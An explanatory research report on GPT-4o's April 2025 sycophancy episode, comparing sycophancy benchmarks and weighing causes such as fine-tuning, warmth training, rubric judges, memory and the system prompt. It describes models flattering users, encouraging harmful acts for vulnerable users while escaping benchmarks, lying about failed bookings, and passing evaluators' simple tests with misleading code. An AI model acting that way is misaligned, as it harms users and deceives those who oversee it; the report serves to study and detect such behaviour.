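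*Don't Blame The Preferences* measures opinion echoing as the share of answers that mirror a subjective opinion the user has expressed. Some of this agreement is coincidence. If half the users favour a policy and half oppose it, a model that always favours it will mirror half of them without adapting to anyone. The change from the untrained model's score is therefore more informative than the score itself.

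*ELEPHANT* (2025) covers excessive emotional validation. Its prompts are requests for advice and posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model marks whether each reply has features such as validating the user's feelings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses matched posts from ELEPHANT that describe the same conflict from each side, which can show whether a model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

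Manipulation has no comparable standard test. The best available method is probably that of Williams and colleagues, who kept the user's message fixed, changed only the notes about the user's character, and compared the replies. A tester can check for deception about a task by comparing what the model told the user with the record of what its tools did.

Suppose a user who has just lost their job wants to bet the rent on a lottery number that hasn't come up for a year. One reply expresses sympathy for the user's fear, explains that the number is no likelier than any other, and advises them to keep the money. Another explains the odds correctly but then praises the user's nerve and encourages the bet. Both pass a factual test, though the second is a much worse answer. ELEPHANT would probably flag the first for validating the user's feelings. If the model gives the first reply to users described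 as independent and the second to users described as gullible, only a comparison of matched profiles will reveal the pattern.

Published rankings show the same problem. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. Of the 70 sycophancy papers they reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with factual errors, 12 covered praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and 11 covered open validation of emotions (a paper could count more than once). The most common kind of test, for agreement with factual errors, is therefore a poor match for GPT-4o, which became notorious for praise and validation.

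Researchers don't agree on which behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but conveying deference through tone averaged 0.21, and experts often disagreed about the same behaviour. A reproduction should therefore report each behaviour separately, because readers would interpret a single sycophancy score differently.

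### When agreement is deserved

A model should agree with a user who is right, and it can sympathize with a user who is upset without being dishonest. A test that doesn't account for this may wrongly classify a kinder or better-informed model as sycophantic.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) showed in *FIGS* that ELEPHANT's scores can easily flag sound replies as sycophantic. They had a language model write 50 pairs of replies to ELEPHANT's prompts. Both replies in a pair opened with the same warm sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other endorsed the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its score for accepting the user's framing did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the team varied the style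 of delivery, that score flagged at least 70% of the sound replies in every style.

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote 200 deliberately cold replies, which scored close to the ideal on ELEPHANT. By the team's measure, more than half of these replies failed to respond properly to what the user had shared. The team was promoting a rival test, so their judge's ratings of the cold replies deserve some caution. The result for the warm pairs is more convincing because the team controlled which conclusion each reply reached.

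Factual tests have a similar weakness. When the same team ran SycEval on 400 questions, one grader flagged 40 changed answers, but it also marked 21 of those changes as going from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids this problem by counting only changes from right to wrong.

The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for their study of preference data deals with warranted agreement more generally. It first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, then rates the model's response on the seven-step scale of agreement. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim called for correction and the model didn't challenge it enough. A model can therefore agree that the Earth orbits the Sun, but not that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Strongly challenging a valid claim is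 a separate error, called inappropriate pushback.

The grader handles claims about personal experience separately, which is useful for the kinds of conversation that went wrong in April 2025. If a user says their boss yelled at them today, nobody can check, so the grader treats the claim as grounded by default and accepts a sympathetic reply. A belief that large groups of people are coordinating against the user is also unverifiable, but the grader labels it distorted because it has features that would worry a mental health professional. Validating that belief can count as a failure.

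Classifying responses by both their type and the validity of the user's claim matters for a reproduction because the public votes showed that people reward agreement with valid and invalid claims alike. A model trained on such votes might only become more willing to agree with users who are right, and a test that counts all agreement would record this as sycophancy.

To check the grader, three authors labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements, and took the majority verdict. The grader matched the majority verdict on 275 answers (92.0%). It also matched agreed expert labels on 92 of 99 held-out cases (92.9%), none of which were among the examples in its instructions. These are good results, but the discussion probably made the human labels look more consistent than independent ones would have been.

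All 24 errors in the larger check went the same way. The grader caught every answer that the humans considered inappropriate agreement, but also flagged 24 of the 168 they considered acceptable, or 14.3%. If that rate held elsewhere and t is the true share of inappropriate agreement, the measured share would be

measured = t + 0.143 · (1 − t)

A rise from 10% to 30% would then appear as a rise from about 23% to 40%. Both figures would be too high, but most of the difference between the two versions would remain. This assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on both versions, which may be false if training also changes the model's tone.

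The method also needs some reference for what is true or reasonable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that it doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values where no such reference exists. Inflated praise for a mediocre poem is therefore hard to grade this way, and directly comparing the trained model's praise with the untrained model's would work better.

### Harmful models with ordinary scores

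Williams and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks would detect the models they had trained on simulated approval. They used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and the toxicity test RealToxicityPrompts.

The first sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions. Each appears on its own and again with remarks such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, and the score is the change in accuracy. In the second, the model gives feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, with and without the user saying that they wrote, like or dislike the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and a program checks the completions for toxic language.

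The models that encouraged theft and drug use often scored no worse on the benchmarks than the original Llama, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the remaining differences disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, so a better score could be misleading.

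The models' harmful behaviour often carried over to unfamiliar prompts. It appeared in sub-environments held out of training, and sometimes in entirely different settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky acts also learned to lie about failed bookings.

A better explanation is that the benchmarks measure something other than what the model learned. In a quiz question, the user has no temptation for the model to endorse, and a reply that warmly encourages a gambler contains no toxic language. The feedback test compares the model's feedback on a poem with and without a remark from the user. It would detect praise that depends on the remark but not a general rise in flattery, because a model that called every poem brilliant would show no difference.

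Targeting makes detection even harder. If a model encouraged harm in every conversation with the 2% of users who reward it and never with anyone else, the average rate of harm would be 2%. A tester who drew conversations at random would need 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one such user. A benchmark without user profiles might never include the clue that triggers the behaviour, however many questions it had.

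Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting answers to prompts like those used in training. Language-model judges can help when the harm is overt, but the filtering trials showed that they easily miss subtler steering. Outside testers of GPT-4o did not have its training prompts, which normally only the developer has, but researchers who run a reproduction have their own.

### What this explains about OpenAI's checks

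OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before release. They included tests of behaviour, but none dedicated to sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, and a user who wants praise for a bad plan isn't malicious.

The benchmark results make claim 5 more believable because they show that a model can become seriously harmful without scoring worse on respected tests. But Williams and colleagues ran tests designed for sycophancy and still found little, while OpenAI released its model without a dedicated sycophancy test.

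GPT-4o's flattery was also not narrowly targeted, since ordinary users noticed it within days, so the 2% result is a poor explanation for OpenAI's failure to catch it. Scoring a random sample of everyday conversations for undeserved praise and agreement would probably have revealed plenty of examples.

Testers might have caught the increase in sycophancy with a fairly simple check. They could have given the old and new versions the same weak business plans and asked reviewers to compare the praise without knowing which version wrote it. The number of complaints suggests that this could have worked, but nobody has run the check on the withdrawn model. The March version was reportedly sycophantic already, so the comparison would have shown only how much the update added.

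### Why an A/B test can't find a fault that users like

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or new model, so a clear difference in their reactions probably comes from the model. OpenAI's tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. They show what people liked or kept using but don't measure whether the model's praise was deserved.

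Suppose an update raises approval by 1 point through clearer answers and by 2 points through flattery. The test shows a gain of 3 points. Testing more users would make that estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects. If users disliked the flattery, approval would fall and the test could reveal the problem, but when they enjoy it, the test counts the flattery as an improvement.

The difficulty is worse when the training reward also comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the A/B test then largely measures what training has already optimised. A good result confirms that the model learned to earn approval, but is weak evidence that approval was the right thing to reward. Meta's live test of heart reactions had this problem, and the loss of helpfulness showed up only in a separate score.

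A/B testers liked a model that many people mocked a few days later. Averaging could explain some of the difference, since mild approval from most users can outweigh strong dislike from a few. People in an A/B test also see only their own conversations, so someone whose plan the model calls brilliant can't easily tell that it praises everyone else's plans just as highly. Screenshots on social media let people make that comparison. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the test to show whether either explanation is right.

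A company can keep the random assignment in its A/B tests and add a better measure of outcomes. Reviewers could grade a sample of conversations from both groups for undeserved agreement, or the company could ask users some weeks later how the advice turned out. OpenAI acknowledged that its own tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

### A checklist for a reproduction

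1. Include an untreated baseline. Run every test on the starting model and on a copy that went through the same training without user approval, then compare the changes. In tests of factual pressure, use questions that all versions answer correctly before the user objects.

2. Test on prompts from the training distribution, meaning new prompts of the same kinds as those used in training. Add everyday requests for feedback on plans and writing, since these resemble the GPT-4o complaints, and let some conversations continue. In the ten-turn conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues used, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply.

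3. Use both vulnerable and ordinary user profiles. Pair each message with both kinds of profile and report the two groups separately, because an overall average can hide harm to a small minority.

4. Train each version with several random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run such as the order of examples. Repeat the evaluation as well. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran their test on unchanged models, the failure rate for sycophancy moved by 3–5 points, so a gap of that size between two single runs would mean little.

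5. Have people check the judge on answers from both the trained and untrained models, without knowing which model wrote them. A judge that mistakes warmth for sycophancy will make more errors on the warmer model and could create a difference that isn't there. The choice of judge can also change the result dramatically. In the SycEval rerun, GPT-4o flagged 93 of the 400 questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, although both were grading exactly the same answers. They agreed on only 29.

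## Other possible causes in training

The April update changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once, so the model could have become more sycophantic for reasons unrelated to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4o was reportedly already sycophantic in March 2025 and became noticeably more so with the April update. A cause that had been present for years could explain the March level without explaining the April jump.

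To explain the jump, a cause must increase sycophancy and differ between the two versions. OpenAI says each update to GPT-4o involves new post-training, and that staff often test many minor adjustments separately before combining them. The example answers, the rewards and the data may all change from one version to the next.

### Imitated examples

The example answers that a model imitates in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may already be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traced sycophancy through the training of three small models whose developers publish the version from each stage. The researchers ran the same three tests on every version: SycEval for giving way on facts, a test of opinion echoing, and ELEPHANT for emotional validation and similar behaviour.

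| Test | Model | Before SFT (base model) | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
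| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was about +0.3 points. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

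The 92% figure overstates the case. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%, so the excess over 50% is more informative. For Tülu 3, that excess was 34.8 points after SFT and 42.0 after preference training. By this measure, 83% of the effect was present after SFT, and preference training added a substantial amount.

The averages also combine opposite changes within one test. In OLMo 3, preference training raised the ELEPHANT score by only 4 points. Among the test's prompts are posts from forum users whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. The share of replies validating these users' feelings rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, while the share accepting their framing of events fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, emotional validation of these users fell during preference training, so the effect seems to depend on the training recipe.

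The large rise in ELEPHANT scores during SFT should also be read with some caution. Base models often don't answer like assistants, and only 15–48% of their replies passed a filter for coherence and relevance. Part of the rise may be ordinary courtesy, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that ELEPHANT's validation score flags sympathetic replies even when the advice is sound. On SycEval, where a sympathetic tone matters much less, all three models scored lower after SFT than before any post-training.

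For each model, the researchers also found a direction in its internal activity that separated agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. On average, preference examples scored about the same as SFT examples in SmolLM3, higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

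This is weaker evidence than the test scores. The number of examples does not reliably indicate their influence, because preference training works on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones. Strengthening the direction at the layer the team chose also barely changed OLMo 3's sycophancy on 20 test prompts, so the direction may not capture the behaviour well in that model.

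There are two good objections to using the study as an alternative explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. First, the researchers did not test a reward built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product. They tested model versions that developers had already made, so their results for preference training reflect the preference comparisons those developers used. Ratings from ChatGPT's users may favour agreement more strongly than those comparisons do. Second, human preferences may have influenced the SFT stage indirectly, because larger models that had already undergone preference training wrote many of the SFT examples. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this influence.

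The other reply is that the cause of a baseline level of sycophancy does not explain a jump. If two versions of a model imitate the same examples, those examples can't be the reason one is worse. SFT could explain the April jump only if the examples changed. That is possible, because OpenAI says that people or existing models write them. If an earlier GPT-4o that already flattered users wrote some of the new examples, the updated model could have learned flattery from them. It would then have agreed with users more often before reinforcement learning began, and training on the primary reward would have had to correct more sycophancy. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether this happened.

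However, a late stage of training can raise sycophancy abruptly. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards typically score things a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. The increase was larger than any that preference training produced in the nine comparisons. The researchers don't explain it, and Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points on the same test during its own final stage. Still, the OLMo 3 result is a reason not to assume that a reward for approval must be responsible when a model becomes more sycophantic after an update.

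### A warmer personality

Training that changes a model's tone may also change the content of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. Four were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the fifth was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's API.

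The training data started as 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations that users had donated. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to be more empathetic, informal and validating, with instructions to keep the meaning and factual accuracy unchanged. The models then learned to imitate the rewritten answers through ordinary SFT, without any rewards or ratings.

The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9). When the user expressed sadness, the difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

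To test sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to the questions, such as the user's guess that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Part of that gap reflects lower accuracy in general, since the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even without a false belief or any emotional remark. The remaining 4 points or so seem to come from a greater tendency to go along with the user.

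Ibrahim and colleagues did more than most to rule out other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations was not enough to cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. The researchers acknowledge that warm and cold answers may differ in ways other than warmth, but the control makes a general side effect of fine-tuning an unlikely explanation.

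The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on such tests before release could easily miss the change.

Warmth training fits the GPT-4o case better than imitated examples in general do. OpenAI wrote on 29 April that it had intended the update to improve the default personality, and that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. According to its longer post, some of the expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style. The models trained for warmth also gained most of it in the first two passes through a fairly small set of answers, so one update would be enough to produce the effect.

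But OpenAI has not said how it tried to improve the personality, and the incomplete list of changes it published on 2 May does not mention personality training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawn update as a case of the trade-off they found, though they did not test that model. Their main tests use questions with factual answers, whereas GPT-4o's users complained mostly about praise and validation. The researchers also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, which is closer to those complaints.

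The personality and thumbs explanations may both be right, because training on user approval can itself make a model warmer. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful when the company rewarded responses predicted to receive hearts. If training on thumbs ratings also made ChatGPT warmer, that warmth could have caused some of the sycophancy, even if users never preferred false answers to true ones. An experiment that adds user approval should therefore measure warmth separately and include a version trained to be equally warm without any feedback.

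### Automated judges

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. A rubric can reward agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in public votes, also ran an experiment on this.

They began with a list of 3,602 values that earlier researchers had observed in conversations with an AI system. An automated search selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote a rubric for each value. The model's instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison,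 each value also had a rubric that prioritised its opposite.

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, separately under each rubric. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores them all. Each answer's training signal is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's score, μ is the average score in the group and σ is the standard deviation of those scores. The algorithm makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

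Dividing by σ can give a slight preference as much influence as a strong one. Suppose three candid answers each score 7.0 and a flattering one scores 7.4. The flattering answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If the scores were 5, 5, 5 and 9, the signals would be the same. A judge that scores flattery only slightly higher can therefore push the model towards it quite hard, provided the answers don't differ much in other ways.

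After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The rate was higher with emphasis than with the opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, with no sign of levelling off by the end.

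The 2.95 points are the difference between two opposite rubrics, which makes the effect of emphasising a value look larger than it was. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so emphasising the values added about 2 points. The researchers had also searched for values likely to produce this result. When they trained on 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. They warn against using the experiment to estimate how often this happens in real products, which seems right.

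A change to a rubric could explain a sudden shift, since a developer can rewrite the criteria between versions and may consider the edit minor. But users would be unlikely to notice a rise of 2 points, and GPT-4o's users noticed the April change within days. Longer training or a more extreme rubric might have a much larger effect, though nobody has shown this for GPT-4o or a model like it. OpenAI says the questions it considers when choosing rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, but it doesn't say which of these a language model grades. Those rules discourage sycophancy, so a judge that applied them well should have made GPT-4o less sycophantic.

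### Rewards from paid evaluators

Researchers suspected before the GPT-4o update that ordinary human evaluation could cause sycophancy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether rewards based on evaluators' judgements teach a model to be convincing when it is wrong. Williams and colleagues cited the study in support of their own experiment with simulated users.

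Wen and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They tried two rewards for the story model, one based on earlier evaluations of such arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how human evaluators checked code. They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 engineering students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

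| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier evaluations | +6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, the story models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. The results looked striking because the researchers presented their training as a standard procedure that nobody had designed to produce deception.

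Later work has weakened the story result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training procedure cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

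Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Chatbot Arena rewards, a newer model and full stories for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near chance (50%). When they kept the newer model but again shortened the stories drastically and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, however, so it also depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

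The original researchers replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who lack time to check a long text. They still regard the deception as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

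Their second point is partly persuasive, because a ChatGPT user who asks a question often can't check the answer either. But it is a poor defence of the claim about standard training. A model that can't see the story has little to learn except how to sound convincing, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally fix that. The critique is also limited, because the critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts also had shortened text, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

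So there is less reason than there seemed to be in 2024 to think that rewards from ordinary evaluators teach models to mislead people, and Williams and colleagues' argument loses some of its outside support. The critics, who include Williams's co-author Micah Carroll, distinguish evaluators' feedback from users' feedback. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in real products, but their experiment doesn't test that.

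Rewards from paid evaluators are also a poor explanation for the April jump. The programs and story answers in this study were persuasive, which is different from praising the user. If GPT-4o's training in March already included such a reward, it could have made the April version worse only if OpenAI changed the reward or trained harder on it. OpenAI credits its primary reward with restraining sycophancy, but nobody outside the company knows whether that reward came from paid evaluators.

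### Fresher data

OpenAI mentions "fresher data" only once in its 2 May post and does not say what the data was. It could have been newer text about the world, recent conversations, new example answers for SFT or more recent human comparisons. Each would affect the model at a different point in training, so we can't tell from the phrase how the data might have contributed to sycophancy.

None of the experiments described here tests it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* shows that training datasets differ in how strongly they activate a model's representation of agreement. The datasets that activated it most strongly often contained descriptions of named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". But the researchers compared datasets by stage and source, and did not train the same model on older and newer versions of one dataset.

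New data could explain a sudden change if it differed enough from the old. For example, recent ChatGPT conversations might include more flattering answers from earlier versions of GPT-4o, or more requests for personal advice. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Training on more of these conversations might make a model more validating or better at handling them, depending on the answers in the data and the rewards those answers received. Without a description of the data, outsiders can't tell which happened.

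A researcher could still test the general idea with a fully open model by keeping the recipe and amount of data fixed and varying only the dates when people wrote the prompts and answers. A rise in sycophancy would show that newer data can have this effect. Finding no rise would be only weak evidence against OpenAI's account, because the researcher's newer data might have nothing in common with the data OpenAI used.

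## Other possible causes in the product: memory and the system prompt

A chatbot can become more sycophantic without any further training, because the user's message is only part of what the model reads. ChatGPT also gives the model OpenAI's system prompt and whatever its memory feature has kept about the user. If s is the system prompt, m the stored memory and x the message, the model gives each possible answer y the probability

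π(y | s, m, x)

Training changes the policy π, but the model's answers can also change while its weights stay fixed, because OpenAI can rewrite the system prompt s for everyone at once and the memory m grows as a person keeps chatting.

### How memory affects agreement

OpenAI wrote on 2 May, without giving figures, that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". Its release process had no test dedicated to sycophancy, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

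In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), Simon Willison looked at what the memory feature stores. ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of his past conversations and inserted it into each new one. The summary covered his home town, his programming interests and his fondness for pelicans. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign with the name of his town.

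A summary like this could encourage agreement by showing the model what the user believes or wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models, using their grader, which separates deserved from undeserved agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each for a particular invented user and designed to draw undeserved agreement from the model. The models answered the same messages under 13 conditions, which differed only in the text placed before the message.

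| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long series of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with an invented user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The maths, science and coding questions alone | −1.45 |

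The long texts ran to about 32,000 tokens. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone did not cause the increase in agreement. Length did not cause it either, since the long neutral text slightly reduced agreement. But conversations with a different invented user also raised agreement, which suggests that personal or social conversation can increase it even when the conversation reveals nothing about the person asking.

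The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages. GPT-4o was one of the 14 models tested, but the version can't have been the April 2025 update, which OpenAI had withdrawn long before the test.

Real memory would probably have a smaller average effect than the matched profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for the user in the profile, so the profile was usually relevant, whereas Willison's pelicans are irrelevant to most of his questions. The team calls the experiment a stress test and warns against reading it as an estimate for deployed products.

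*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then put either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile distilled from it in front of ten requests for personal advice.

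The requests came from forum posts by people whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
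| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues supplied the profiles with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and they suggest that this instruction may explain the difference. Some of the apparent effect of memory may therefore come from the system prompt.

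They also tried unrelated text with no information about the user, and it raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. This conflicts with the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, though the models, texts and tests all differed. The Llama result is the least reliable because the researchers discarded more than half of the unrelated texts after Llama responded to them with gibberish.

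Memory can have far worse effects on selected examples. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief might bias the answer. But an automated search chose the combinations of memories and questions because they made models fail, so the figure shows how badly memory can go wrong, not how often it does.

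These results make it believable that memory contributed to sycophancy "in some cases", as OpenAI said, and they give some reason to suspect a broader effect than OpenAI had seen. But the size of the effect varies so much between models that the results can't show how much memory contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour.

### When ChatGPT's memory changed

OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory on 10 April 2025, two weeks before it began releasing the sycophantic update. Until then, ChatGPT had drawn on individual saved memories. Now it could also refer to all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a page the company kept updating. Plus and Pro subscribers got the expansion first, and free users began receiving a lighter version on 3 June. The expansion excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area at launch, as TechRadar's *OpenAI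 just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* (2025) reported.

If this expansion had been the main cause, complaints should have risen from about 10 April and come mostly from paying users outside those countries. The public examples are too haphazard to test either prediction properly. But complaints became widespread after the model update, which is some evidence that expanded memory alone was not enough to cause them.

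The update also changed how GPT-4o saved memories, according to an announcement relayed in LatestLY's *OpenAI Releases Improved GPT-4o With Memory Saving, Enhanced STEM Problem-Solving*. OpenAI has not explained how this change related to the memory feature launched on 10 April. The updated model may have relied more heavily on information already in memory. If so, neither the feature nor the new model alone would have produced as much sycophancy, and the timing of the feature's launch would be weak evidence of how much it contributed.

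### What the prompt change shows

The first fix, on the night of 27 April, changed the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote". OpenAI published neither version, but someone who specialises in bypassing chatbots' restrictions had extracted both, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows them side by side.

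The earlier prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation, including "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement dropped this passage and added "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." It also included instructions to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

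OpenAI said that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Willison, who was among those who had blamed the line, then added a correction. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the update. If so, it can't explain a sudden change by itself, though a newly trained model might have followed it more closely.

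OpenAI published no measurement of how well the new prompt worked. Even a large improvement would not have identified the cause, because the new prompt made two changes. It removed the old passage, which should help if the old prompt was responsible, and added an instruction to avoid flattery, which should help even if the weights were responsible. Separating these effects would take a third prompt that drops the old passage and adds nothing. Running the March and April models with all three prompts would show how much of the problem came from the new weights, how much came from the old wording, and whether the two made each other worse.

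### How far a prompt can move a model

During the incident, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting could not easily undo sycophancy once fine-tuning had put it into the weights, The Decoder reported. He may be right that prompting can't remove the tendency, but later evidence suggests it can suppress much of the behaviour.

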